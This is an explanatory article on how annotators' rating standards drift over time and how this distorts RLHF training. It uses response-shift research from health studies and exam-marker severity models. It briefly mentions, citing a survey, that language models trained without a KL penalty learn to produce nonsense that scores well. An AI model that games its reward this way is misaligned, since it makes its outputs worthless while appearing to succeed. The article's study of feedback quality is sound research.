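# Response shift and drifting rater standards in long-running human feedback

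## How ratings become a training target and how a rater's standard can change

Developers train and test AI systems on ratings that paid annotators and ordinary users supply over months or years. In that time, raters can change their standards. Health researchers found the same problem in patients who report on their own health. They call it response shift, which occurs when a person's ratings change differently from the thing being rated because the ratings have come to mean something different to that person.

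Suppose an annotator accepts a chatbot's explanation of compound interest in January. In December the developer shows the annotator the same saved text, and the annotator, who does not recognise it, rejects it. The arithmetic is as correct as it was in January. Training on both labels would give the model contradictory feedback about the same answer, and a developer who tracks only the acceptance rate may conclude that the chatbot has got worse.

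### From human labels to a trained model

The usual way to turn such labels into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. First, people judge a language model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those judgments to predict how people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. In practice, developers repeat these steps several times.

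Human judgments can be absolute or comparative. In an absolute judgment, the rater assesses one item against a standard held in mind and gives, for example, a score out of five, a thumbs-up, or an accept or reject decision. In a comparative judgment, the rater picks the better of two items seen together. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep scores as side information. But absolute judgments also enter training. Some products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers, and an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can learn from those signals. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one.

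To fit a reward model to comparisons, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns the difference between two items' quality scores into the probability that a judge prefers one of them. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by reducing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices.

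The third step maximizes the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It combines the reward-model step and the policy step into a single loss, which Lambert derives in *Lecture 6* from the same Bradley–Terry formula.

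Casper and colleagues write the usual assumption as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on a person H, an example x and random noise ε. The formula has no term for time, so it treats the person as unchanging. The same survey lists the fact that people's preferences depend on context and evolve over time as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, adds that preferences drift both during and after labelling. This is a difficulty for a practice that collects each label once and later trains on it repeatedly.

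### Recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization

Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe three changes in a person that can stop their ratings from reflecting the thing rated. Sprangers and Schwartz had grouped the three together in their 1999 work on quality of life.

Recalibration is a change in the rater's internal standard, so that the same quality gets a different score. A patient rates their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then the patient suffers renal colic, an extreme acute pain, and learns how bad pain can be. The back hurts as much as before, but the patient now rates it 3. An annotator might recalibrate after months of reading much better answers. The explanation of compound interest is as clear as before, but the annotator now expects more of an explanation before accepting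 it.

Reprioritization is a change in how much weight the rater gives to each aspect of quality. After a car crash that leaves permanent motor deficits, a person judging their quality of life may come to give good relationships more weight than physical functioning. Similarly, an annotator may consider both tone and accuracy throughout, but start to put accuracy ahead of a friendly tone after approving a few friendly answers that turned out to be false.

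In reconceptualization, the rater comes to understand the rated quality differently, so the list of aspects itself changes. Someone who has been through a depressive disorder may begin to count exhaustion as part of mental health, having earlier considered it physical. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They are describing differences between people, but the meaning can also change for one person. An annotator who once took "helpful" to mean informative may gradually come to ask whether the reader could act on the answer.

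Under Vanier and colleagues' definition, response shift occurs when change in the quality that scores should measure (target change) does not fully explain change in the scores themselves (observed change). They treat recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization as causes of response shift rather than part of its definition, a point on which the field has long disagreed.

Target change is hard to measure in a patient because nobody can inspect quality of life directly. A saved answer has fixed text, so its target change is zero unless its correctness depends on the date, as it would if the answer named the current prime minister. When target change is zero, any systematic change in the ratings must come from the raters or the conditions they work in. An unchanged item that raters rescore at intervals to detect such changes is called an anchor item.

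### A rating model, and what cancels in a comparison

A small model makes the differences exact. The notation is this reference's own. Let f₁, f₂ and so on stand for the features of an answer that a rater attends to, such as accuracy and warmth, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights the rater gives them. Perceived quality is the weighted sum

q(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

An absolute label is positive when q(x) exceeds a threshold c. A comparison depends on q(a) − q(b), which replaces r(a) − r(b) in the Bradley–Terry formula. Recalibration changes c or stretches the scale by multiplying every q by some factor s. Reprioritization changes the weights, and reconceptualization changes which features are in the sum. The line between the last two is partly a matter of convenience, because one could describe a new feature as an old one whose weight used to be zero.

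The patient with renal colic probably fits the stretched scale better than the moved threshold. After the colic, 0 still means no pain, but 10 means worse pain than before. The same ten points now cover a wider range of pain, so the old ratings are multiplied by 0.6, and pain once rated 5 is now rated 3.

In a comparison the threshold drops out, because both answers face the same one:

(q(a) − c) − (q(b) − c) = q(a) − q(b).

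The other changes do not cancel. A stretch makes the difference s × (q(a) − q(b)), and new weights or new features change q itself.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the consequences. Answer a scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while answer b scores 5 for accuracy and 8 for warmth. In January the rater weights accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3, and accepts any answer with a weighted total above 6. In the table's last row the rater also looks for sources, on which answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 9. The weights are then 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for warmth and 0.3 for sources.

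| State of the rater | q(a) | q(b) | Threshold | Label on a | Label on b | Chance of preferring a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6 | accept | reject | 71% |
| December, higher threshold | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7 | reject | reject | 71% |
| December, scale compressed (s = 0.8) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6 | reject | reject | 67% |
| December, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6 | reject | accept | 23% |
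| December, sources count too | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6 | reject | accept | 20% |

The rater accepts answer a in January and rejects it in every December row, so we can't tell from the rejection alone what changed. If the threshold rose, the odds in the comparison stay the same. If the scale was compressed, the rater still favours a, but less decisively. If the weights or features changed, the preference reverses, and a reward model fitted to such comparisons would push the policy towards warmer or better sourced answers.

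A stretch is milder because it never changes which answer the rater is more likely to choose, but it can still affect training. Multiplying every reward by s has the same effect on the policy as dividing the penalty coefficient β by s. Compressing the scale therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point, while expanding it allows the policy to move further away. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect the policy.

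Exam researchers used paired comparisons to cancel out differences in judges' severity long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that severity does not matter when judges compare pairs of exam scripts, because the result depends only on the scripts' relative merit, not on how good or bad a judge thinks they are in absolute terms. He credits the formal argument to Andrich (1978). Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, give the example of two judges who agree on which of two pieces of work is better, even though the severe judge thinks both deserve a B and the lenient judge thinks both deserve an A.

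Comparing two items removes the rater's threshold, c, only if both items face the same c. *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges* describes this condition as the judge being consistently harsh or lenient. It is plausible when one person sees the two items side by side, but it fails when a developer builds the comparison from absolute judgments made on different dates. For example, an early model's answer might have quality 6.5 and meet a threshold of 6, while a later, better model's answer has quality 7.2 and meets a threshold of 7. The early answer passes by 0.5 and the later one by only 0.2, so ranking them by margin puts the worse answer first. A "both are bad" button on a comparison screen also reintroduces the threshold, because pressing it is an absolute judgment.

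Viewing answers side by side can also distort judgment. Bramley describes an effect called simultaneous contrast, a term used by Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who developed the theory of paired comparison in the 1920s. When a tall person stands next to a short one, the tall person may look taller and the short one shorter. In the rating model, this effect counts as a stretch, and changing how the screen presents the two answers could plausibly alter it.

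### Changes in the labels that resemble a changed standard

Labels collected in December can differ from those collected in January even if no rater's standard has changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data, describes it as labels that change over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. That description is too broad to guide a correction. Strictly defined, rater drift is any systematic change over time in how a rater scores the same material, whatever the cause, and response shift is the part caused by a change in what the rating means to the rater. Random inconsistency, fatigue, a changing pool of raters, changing material and revised instructions can all produce similar patterns in the data.

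Annotators can contradict themselves even when their standard hasn't changed. Thurstone assumed that the same object makes a somewhat different impression on the same judge each time. Suppose that because of this noise, the compound-interest answer has a 69% chance of acceptance on any one reading. The annotator will then accept it in January and reject it in December about 21% of the time, and will do the reverse equally often. A higher threshold, by contrast, produces more flips from acceptance to rejection than back. A single flip is therefore poor evidence that the standard has changed. A batch of anchor items is much better evidence because it can show whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other.

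Researchers usually measure this inconsistency by test–retest, giving annotators some of the same items again after an interval. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this the standard method and says it takes a lot of time and money. Some inconsistent answers don't reflect any opinion, and survey researchers call these non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues warn against assuming that such answers average out, since the inconsistency in the two datasets they examined leaned in a particular direction. They also point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable on a retest, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

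Fatigue can also change ratings, even when a rater's standard stays the same. Casper and colleagues list attention decay and time pressure among the causes of annotators' mistakes, and add that payment per example encourages people to cut corners. Fatigue should depend more on hours worked than on the date, and rest should undo it, while a changed standard should persist after a weekend off. A developer could help tell the two apart by comparing ratings from the first and last hours of shifts, but outsiders mostly cannot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that the available datasets often include timestamps but usually lack time on task, breaks and workload.

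Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also work out when a passing condition such as strain would affect training. They rewrite the Bradley–Terry formula so that each score depends on the rater's state at the time, and the reward model then learns from an average over all the states in the data. If the states vary independently around a stable centre, they act like extra noise, and a larger dataset reduces their effect. But when one state becomes more common for a long period and pulls judgments in the same direction, more data will not remove its effect. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, and acknowledge that most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking.

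An average rating can also change because different people are doing the rating. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators accept the saved answer in January, and by December 20 of those 60 have been replaced by stricter newcomers who reject it. Acceptance falls from 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Deliberate selection can have the same effect. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI has described choosing evaluators for their agreement with its researchers' judgments, so a new round of hiring could bring in a new standard. A developer can detect the turnover by following the same individuals over time, but this requires records linking each label to a person, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that rater identities are not reliably available.

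In practice, the answers change too. Developers want labels on outputs from the model they are training or a close relative of it, as Lambert explains, so annotators in December read different text from annotators in January. If scores rise because the answers improved, that is target change, and the scores are working as intended. If scores stay flat, the answers may not have changed in quality, or they may have improved while the raters grew stricter, so that the two changes cancelled out. Anchor items distinguish these possibilities. The new answers still matter, though, because a run of better ones gives raters something new to compare the old ones against, which may itself cause recalibration. The reward model also influences the policy, which determines what raters see next, so features the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the material, according to Casper and colleagues.

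Revised instructions may be the hardest of these to recognise from the labels alone. Annotators work from long documents that set out priorities and corner cases. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the buyer uses the first weeks to calibrate and to narrow the goals and the method, and expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. A new version of the document can change the threshold, the weights or the features, as the three kinds of shift do. Developers can tell the cases apart if they have dated copies of the instructions, and they need to because the remedies differ. If an annotator's standard has drifted unintentionally, the developer may want to adjust the December labels back towards January's. If the developer rewrote the instructions in June, the December labels are what it asked for and the January labels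 need redoing.

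## How response shift was found and measured in trainees and patients

The idea of response shift came from a training course that seemed to have backfired. In 1979, Howard, Ralph and colleagues described an Air Force communication skills workshop that aimed to make participants less dogmatic. According to *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007), participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before, but said in interviews that it had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been to begin with. Vanier and colleagues add that the interviewees thought the workshop had helped them. A participant could have become less dogmatic and still given a higher rating, having learned to recognise dogmatism in habits that once seemed harmless.

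Howard's team ran the workshop again and split the participants into two groups. One group rated themselves before and after, as usual. The other gave both ratings at the end, one for the present and one for how they had been before the workshop. The before-and-after group reported no change in dogmatism, while 71% of the group that looked back reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of themselves at the end did not differ significantly, so they differed only in how they rated their starting point.

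People may like to think that a course was worth their time, so the team then collected evidence that did not depend on self-ratings. In one experiment they randomly assigned women who had scored as highly feminine on a sex-role questionnaire to a control group or to groups that practised skills stereotyped as masculine. They also coded the women's spoken replies to eight taped situations before and after the training. Of 12 comparisons between trained and untrained women, 4 were statistically significant with the ordinary first rating as the baseline, and 8 were with the retrospective rating. Change in the coded replies also correlated more closely with the retrospective version of the self-ratings.

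The last experiment followed students on a semester-long course in helping skills, who held half-hour interviews with volunteer clients before and after the course. Judges who rated the interviews found that the students had improved. The retrospective comparison also showed improvement, but the ordinary before-and-after comparison showed no overall effect. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original ratings. On average the students recalled them almost exactly, even though they now rated their earlier skills differently.

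### From workplaces and classrooms to quality of life

Howard's team was interested only in recalibration. Vanier and colleagues explain that three years earlier, in research on organisations, Golembiewski had distinguished recalibration, which he called "beta change", from reconceptualization, which he called "gamma change".

Sprangers and Schwartz combined the two lines of work in 1999, added reprioritization, and applied the result to health. They wanted to explain why some patients with life-threatening diseases reported stable or even improving quality of life, contrary to researchers' expectations. Sprangers and Schwartz proposed that a health event, which they called the catalyst, sets off psychological mechanisms such as coping or comparing oneself with others. These mechanisms can then change what the patient means by a good life. How much it changes depends on the patient's personality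 and other lasting characteristics.

In 2004 Rapkin and Schwartz divided appraisal, their term for how a patient arrives at an answer, into four parts. *Depression trajectories during the COVID-19 pandemic* matches these parts to the kinds of change. A new frame of reference corresponds to reconceptualization. A new standard of comparison corresponds to recalibration, as when a patient who used to compare pain with the worst they had ever felt now compares it with what the doctor told them to expect. Reprioritization can occur when patients draw on different experiences or when they combine the same experiences with a different emphasis.

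### Rating the past again: the then-test

The retrospective rating that Howard's team used is now called the then-test, and it remains the most common way to look for response shift. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* describes its use with patients who had undergone surgery for glioma, a type of brain tumour. Six months after their first questionnaire, patients rated their present health and then immediately re-rated their health at the time of that questionnaire. A research nurse told them to judge their earlier health as they now saw it, and stressed that they should not try to remember and copy their old answers.

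Suppose a trainee rates their own listening skills 5 out of 10 before a course and 5 after it. The trainer then asks them to re-rate their skills from before the course, and the trainee gives a 3.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | after − before = 5 − 5 | 0 |
| Target change, as the then-test estimates it | after − then-test = 5 − 3 | 2 |
| Recalibration | before − then-test = 5 − 3 | 2 |

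In general, observed change equals target change minus recalibration. Here the trainee improved by two points, but their standard also rose by two points, so the ordinary ratings show no change.

The calculation depends on trainees applying the same standard to the present and the past, which is plausible when they make the two ratings minutes apart. It also depends on them accurately remembering what they were like before the course, which is harder to guarantee.

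A trainee who learned nothing could produce the same three numbers. This trainee correctly rates their skills 5 both before and after the course. Because they expect courses to work, they assume they were worse before and give their earlier self a 3. Psychologists call this expectation an implicit theory of change. Effort justification has the same effect, because someone who has put weeks into a course has a reason to remember a low starting point. Social desirability, the wish to give the answer that the person asking would like to hear, also has this effect.

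*Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* measured quality of life in patients without natural teeth before they received new dentures and again three months later. The dentures improved the patients' quality of life if the then-test gives the right baseline, but had no effect if the original rating does. The researchers preferred the then-test but acknowledged that patients might have rated their past quality of life lower to fit their expectations of high-quality dentures. The study had no independent measure of change to show which baseline was right.

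In Howard's experiment with the taped situations, the gap between the original and retrospective ratings appeared among the trained women but not in the control group. That counts against ordinary forgetting, which should affect both groups. But the control group had no course to justify and no reason to expect improvement, so comparing the groups can't rule out the other explanations. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, recommend a placebo control where possible and suggest checking whether the gap is larger in people who score high on a social desirability questionnaire.

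Howard's memory check is also limited, because it is reassuring only when people can recall their old ratings, as the students could. Failure to recall them is ambiguous, since a person who has adopted a new standard may be unable to reconstruct answers given under the old one. Sprangers and colleagues therefore doubt that the check is sound.

The original rating can also be wrong. *Invalidity of True Experiments* lists several reasons, including poor understanding of what the scale measures, a drugged or distressed state, and deliberate exaggeration to get treatment. If a patient overstates their symptoms to get into a clinic and later describes them honestly on the then-test, the two ratings will differ even though the patient's standard hasn't changed.

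The then-test has the best support where researchers can check it against performance. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* reports, as Howard's team did, that the then-test agreed better with an objective measure of change than the ordinary comparison of before and after ratings did. No comparable check exists for quality of life, so the then-test's success with trainees is weaker evidence that it works for patients.

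### Fixed descriptions and self-chosen priorities

Researchers can avoid asking about the past by having participants rate the same vignette, a short description of an imaginary patient's health, on several occasions. The vignette serves as an anchor item for patients. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) classes vignettes as a way to detect reprioritization, although a stricter or more lenient standard would also change the ratings.

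Vignettes only help if people judge the imaginary patient as they judge themselves. Someone who has never had the condition described may change their rating for reasons that have little to do with their own health. Random inconsistency is also a problem. In one of the interview studies collected in *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026), participants' ratings of the same vignettes changed over time, but in no particular direction. Asking participants to think aloud did not reveal why. The researchers concluded that vignettes may be unsuitable for studying response shift in people with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis.

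The Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, or SEIQoL, lets patients define the scale. Each patient names the five areas of life that matter most to them and rates how well each is going. They then use an adjustable pie chart to divide 100 points among the areas as weights. The overall score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight. In the previous section's rating model, this means the patient writes down both the features and the weights.

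When patients repeat the exercise, new weights suggest reprioritization and new areas suggest reconceptualization. SEIQoL can't detect recalibration unless researchers combine it with another method, such as the then-test. Because the weights must total 100 points, a patient who retires and takes 20 points away from work has to give them to other areas, so family may appear to have become more important when only work has become less so. A patient who leaves out an area may have forgotten it or stopped thinking about it because it is now going well.

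### Detecting a shift in the pattern of answers

In 2005 Oort proposed a statistical method that needs only the ordinary questionnaires from before and after. It uses structural equation modelling, in which analysts explain people's scores on several scales by a smaller number of quantities they cannot observe directly. For example, a patient's scores for pain, vitality and social functioning may all depend partly on their overall health. For each scale, the model has the form

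y = τ + λη + ε.

Here y is the patient's score and η is their overall health. The intercept τ is the expected score when η is zero, and the loading λ is how much the score rises when η rises by one unit. The residual ε is the part of the score that overall health doesn't explain.

If τ, λ and the variance of ε stay the same between the two occasions, the scale has measurement invariance over time, and a change in its average score reflects a change in health. If one of them differs, two patients in the same health who answer on different occasions will tend to give different answers. Sébille and colleagues explain which kind of response shift each difference corresponds to.

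| What changes over time | Kind of shift | What it means for the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Uniform recalibration | People in the same health now score higher or lower by a constant amount |
| Residual variance | Non-uniform recalibration | People have stretched or compressed the scale |
| Value of a loading | Reprioritization | The score depends more or less strongly on overall health |
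| Pattern of loadings | Reconceptualization | The score becomes related to overall health, or stops being related to it |

The method also gives the size of each shift. Set average health before treatment to 0 and call the average afterwards κ. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two occasions, the observed change in a scale's average splits into three parts:

(τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ + λ₁κ.

The observed change in patients' questionnaire scores has three parts: recalibration, reprioritization or reconceptualization, and real change in health. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) divides the first two, which are the response shift terms, by a standard deviation to get effect sizes that researchers can compare across questionnaires.

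In an invented example, surgery lowers average health by 0.5, and vitality scores have a standard deviation of 1. The loading for vitality rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the intercept rises by 0.3. The decline in health takes 0.30 off the vitality score, and the higher loading takes off another 0.10. The higher intercept, which reflects recalibration, adds 0.30. The observed score therefore falls by only 0.10, a third of the drop due to worse health alone.

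*Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* applies a version of this method to cancer patients who completed the SF-36, a widely used 36-question health survey, before and after treatment. The researchers found recalibration in the question "Have you felt calm and peaceful?" Patients with the same underlying mental health gave this question a higher answer after treatment than before. Across the survey, 10 questions showed a significant change when the researchers treated the answers as ordinary numbers, while their estimates of true change were significant for 18. Part of that difference comes from modelling the answers as ordered categories, not from correcting for response shift.

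Item response theory applies similar reasoning to single questions. In the simplest case, the chance that a person agrees with a statement is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here θ is the person's health, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the answer depends on health. A change in difficulty suggests recalibration, and a change in discrimination suggests reprioritization. Rasch models are simpler and hold discrimination fixed, so they can detect only recalibration.

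These methods don't rely on memory, so their agreement with the then-test is informative. *Item response theory and factor analysis* compared them with the then-test in women with breast cancer after surgery and at three and six months, and found that the results largely agreed about recalibration. One exception was insomnia at six months, for which the then-test found a shift but the item response model's result narrowly missed the researchers' strict significance threshold.

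However, the statistical methods depend on only a minority of the questions having shifted, because the stable ones are the reference for the rest. If patients become more generous on every question at once, the change will look like an improvement in health. The kinds of shift are also easy to confuse. If patients start using a narrower range of a pain scale, its loading shrinks, so an analyst may think they care less about pain when they have only learned how bad pain can be.

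Most methods also assume that people shift in the same direction. *Identifying patterns of adaptation in breast cancer patients with cancer‐related fatigue* tested this assumption by dividing patients into subgroups whose scores followed similar courses, then applying Oort's method to each. It found several forms of response shift in every subgroup.

### How common and how large the shifts are

Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 quantitative studies published before 2021. Researchers detected at least one response shift in 130 of them (87%). But most of these studies tested many scales and many kinds of change, and researchers detected only 793 of 4,868 possible effects (16%).

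| Method | Studies | Studies that detected a shift | Effects tested | Effects detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 82 | 87% | 1,004 | 39% |
| Structural equation models | 44 | 80% | 3,139 | 8% |
| Individualized methods such as SEIQoL | 12 | 100% | 31 | 74% |
| All methods | 150 | 87% | 4,868 | 16% |

Researchers detected recalibration in 28% of 2,085 tests. They detected reprioritization and reconceptualization, together with a few effects of unknown kind, in 7.5% of 2,783 tests. Part of the difference is due to method, since the then-test detects only recalibration and does so often. But recalibration was also more common in tests that used structural equation models, at 16.4% compared with 3.7% for the other two kinds.

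If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone would produce detections at about that last rate. The studies used different thresholds, so the detections aren't necessarily false, but there is little statistical evidence that changes in priorities or concepts are common in patients' questionnaire scores.

The typical effect is small. Researchers conventionally call a Cohen's *d* (a difference expressed in standard deviations) of 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The median recalibration effect was 0.22 for both the then-test and structural equation models. For reprioritization and reconceptualization in structural equation models, the median was 0.10.

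Even these medians may somewhat overstate the shift. The reviewers converted every effect to an absolute value, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. In samples of 50 people with no true shift, half of the measured effects would still exceed roughly 0.1. For structural equation models, researchers had detected 95.5% of the effects with a known size, so the median largely excludes cases where they detected no shift.

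Averages can also hide larger shifts. If half the patients in a study become stricter and half more lenient, the group average may not change. Sawatzky and colleagues found effects ranging from zero to large, and they consider this variation their most striking result. They add that a small shift can matter when the effect being studied is also small. For instance, telling clinicians how their patients answered such questionnaires improves patients' reported health only slightly, and a response shift of similar size could mask that benefit or be mistaken for it.

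### How patients describe the change

Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed 14 studies that used interviews or other qualitative methods and had response shift as a main focus. In ten of them, researchers reported evidence of recalibration. Patients compared themselves with people who were more ill or with their own worst days, and many had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. One person with lung cancer said, "I already told you that I would change my standards." Survivors of stem cell transplants called their quality of life good "considering" what they had been through.

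Researchers reported reprioritization in seven studies. Among the transplant survivors, 57% said different things now mattered to them. Work, money and a tidy home mattered less, while family, friends and small pleasures such as sitting in the garden mattered more.

Reconceptualization was the hardest kind of response shift to identify. Researchers in eight studies concluded that it had occurred, but few explained which aspects of quality of life had changed in meaning, and some patients struggled to say whether their idea of quality of life had changed at all. The change was clearer in a study of people on dialysis, who first described their lives in terms of thriving and later in terms of surviving. As their health declined further, some began to ask whether life on dialysis still met their standard. Their priorities and definition of quality of life changed together, and several other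 research teams also found the two difficult to separate.

Two of the studies tested the then-test by asking patients to explain their answers. Among 65 cancer patients whose comments on fatigue could be interpreted, 51 said their original and retrospective ratings were equivalent. The other 14 gave evidence of a shift, but in different directions. Eleven had come to see their initial symptoms as milder on some questions, and six as worse, with three people in both groups. Averaging over all 65 patients would hide much of this.

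The other study involved people with HIV/AIDS. In 247 cases, the original and retrospective ratings differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. Some of these people described recalibration, while nobody whose ratings closely matched did. But many attributed the difference to better or worse health, their treatment or how they looked after themselves. A gap on the then-test therefore seems to reflect recalibration along with other things.

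Changes in reasoning appear to be much more common than changes in scores. When cancer patients thought aloud while answering the same questions before and after radiotherapy, they used a different comparison group in 44% of 342 pairs of answers. Patients understood the question differently in 57% of the pairs that researchers could assess. These rates are far above the 16% in the statistical review. A person can reason differently and still give the same answer, and a conversation reveals differences that may be too small or too inconsistent to change an average.

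### What counts as response shift, and whether to remove it

The dispute over whether the three kinds are types or causes of response shift matters when a patient's priorities change without affecting the score. For example, if a patient rates both family life and mobility at 6, shifting weight from one to the other leaves the overall score at 6. This is a response shift under the 1999 definition, which applies the term to the change in meaning itself, but not under the 2021 definition by Vanier and colleagues, which requires an effect on the score.

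Rapkin and Schwartz prefer to define response shift by changes in appraisal that explain an unexpected change in quality of life. In *What should progress in response-shift research look like?* (2021), they find it unsatisfactory that the field has not reconciled its definitions after 25 years. But their own approach needs a valid measure of appraisal, and Sprangers and colleagues object that the existing questionnaires mix up how people judge their lives with how their lives are going.

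Under the 2021 definition, response shift requires a gap between observed change and target change, but the gap alone does not establish it. Sébille and colleagues give the example of patients who rate their most acute pain lower at follow-up, although their general pain has hardly changed. These patients may have got used to pain and recalibrated. Or they may have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain, in which case their answers mean the same as before. A statistical model would flag the question about acute pain in both cases.

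Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can attribute such a gap to a change in meaning with certainty. They recommend interviewing at least some respondents, for example by showing them their earlier answers and asking open questions about the differences. These interviews can provide evidence of whether the meaning changed, although respondents may misremember or be unable to put their reasoning into words.

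Researchers also disagree about whether response shift is an error. Howard's team called it a bias, and it does make two treatments harder to compare in a trial, but many health researchers regard it as a sign of resilience. Sprangers and colleagues try to distinguish adaptation from response shift. A patient who learns to cope with fatigue through a mindfulness course may really have a better life, and a higher score then reflects target change. Response shift is only the part of the change in score that comes from using the scale differently.

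The distinction works less well when people change their idea of a good life. Vanier and colleagues acknowledge an objection from writers on disability, who argue that life with a disability can be good and that coping can change what quality of life means. On this view, there may be no fixed quantity that both the earlier and later scores measure. A researcher comparing two operations still needs a common scale and has reason to correct for the shift, but a doctor who wants to know how a patient's life is going now should probably accept the patient's current standard.

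### What carries over to annotators

Earlier definitions of response shift covered only people's judgments of themselves. Sprangers and colleagues extended the concept to any subjective evaluation that relies on personal criteria, including judgments of other people and objects such as works of art. An annotator's rating of a chatbot's answer fits this description.

A patient who takes a then-test has to remember a past private state, but an annotator can reread an old answer as an anchor item. If the annotator gave that answer a 5 in January and gives it a 3 in December, while a new answer receives a 5, the arithmetic is the same as for the trainee. The rating stays at 5 because the answers have improved by two points and the standard has risen by the same amount.

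Saved answers, used as anchor items, also reveal a shift that the statistical methods miss. If annotators become stricter about accuracy, tone and completeness all at once, a structural equation model of their scores will show a decline in quality. Because the saved answers stay the same, lower scores on them show that the annotators' standards have changed.

An annotator who recognises the answer may repeat the old score, just as a patient may copy a remembered one. Revised instructions or fatigue could also explain a change in scores, as the painkillers could for patients, so developers would still need to ask annotators why they chose their scores. Developers could also borrow from SEIQoL by occasionally asking annotators to divide 100 points among the aspects of a good answer, although the weights people state may differ from the ones they use.

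*An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* reports that explicitly worded points on the response scale helped to reduce response shift among trainees. Clearer scales may also help with annotators, because a rubric that describes what a 3 and a 5 look like leaves them less to reinterpret than one that runs from "poor" to "excellent".

Patients have special authority over what makes their own lives good, so a change in their priorities deserves respect even when it complicates a trial. Annotators usually judge on behalf of someone else, so their later standard does not have the same authority. It may be better informed, like that of Howard's trainees, or it may reflect boredom with a familiar style of answer. Howard's team could check against judges' ratings of the students' interviews. A developer needs a similar outside check, such as an expert's verdict on whether the answer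 is correct, to know whether the January or the December rating is more accurate.

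## How exam boards keep markers' severity constant

Essay marking is the closest long-standing parallel to paid annotation. An exam board hires many markers, gives them a written mark scheme and has them mark for days or weeks. Ofqual (2025), which regulates exams in England, counted more than 17 million scripts from that year's school exams and around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. A student's grade shouldn't depend on who marked the script or when, so boards have spent decades measuring severity, a marker's tendency to give the same work lower marks than other markers would.

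### A model with a term for the marker

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It takes the kind of item response model that health researchers fit to patients' answers and adds the marker. When a marker is deciding between a mark of k and the mark just below it,

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − b − c − dₖ.

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, c is the marker's severity, and dₖ is the difficulty of that step up the scale. Severity is labelled c because it plays the same role as the threshold in the first section's rating model. Suppose θ − b − dₖ is 1 for the step from a 3 to a 4. A marker with a severity of 0 gives the 4 in 73% of decisions between those two scores, and a marker with a severity of 1 gives it in 50%.

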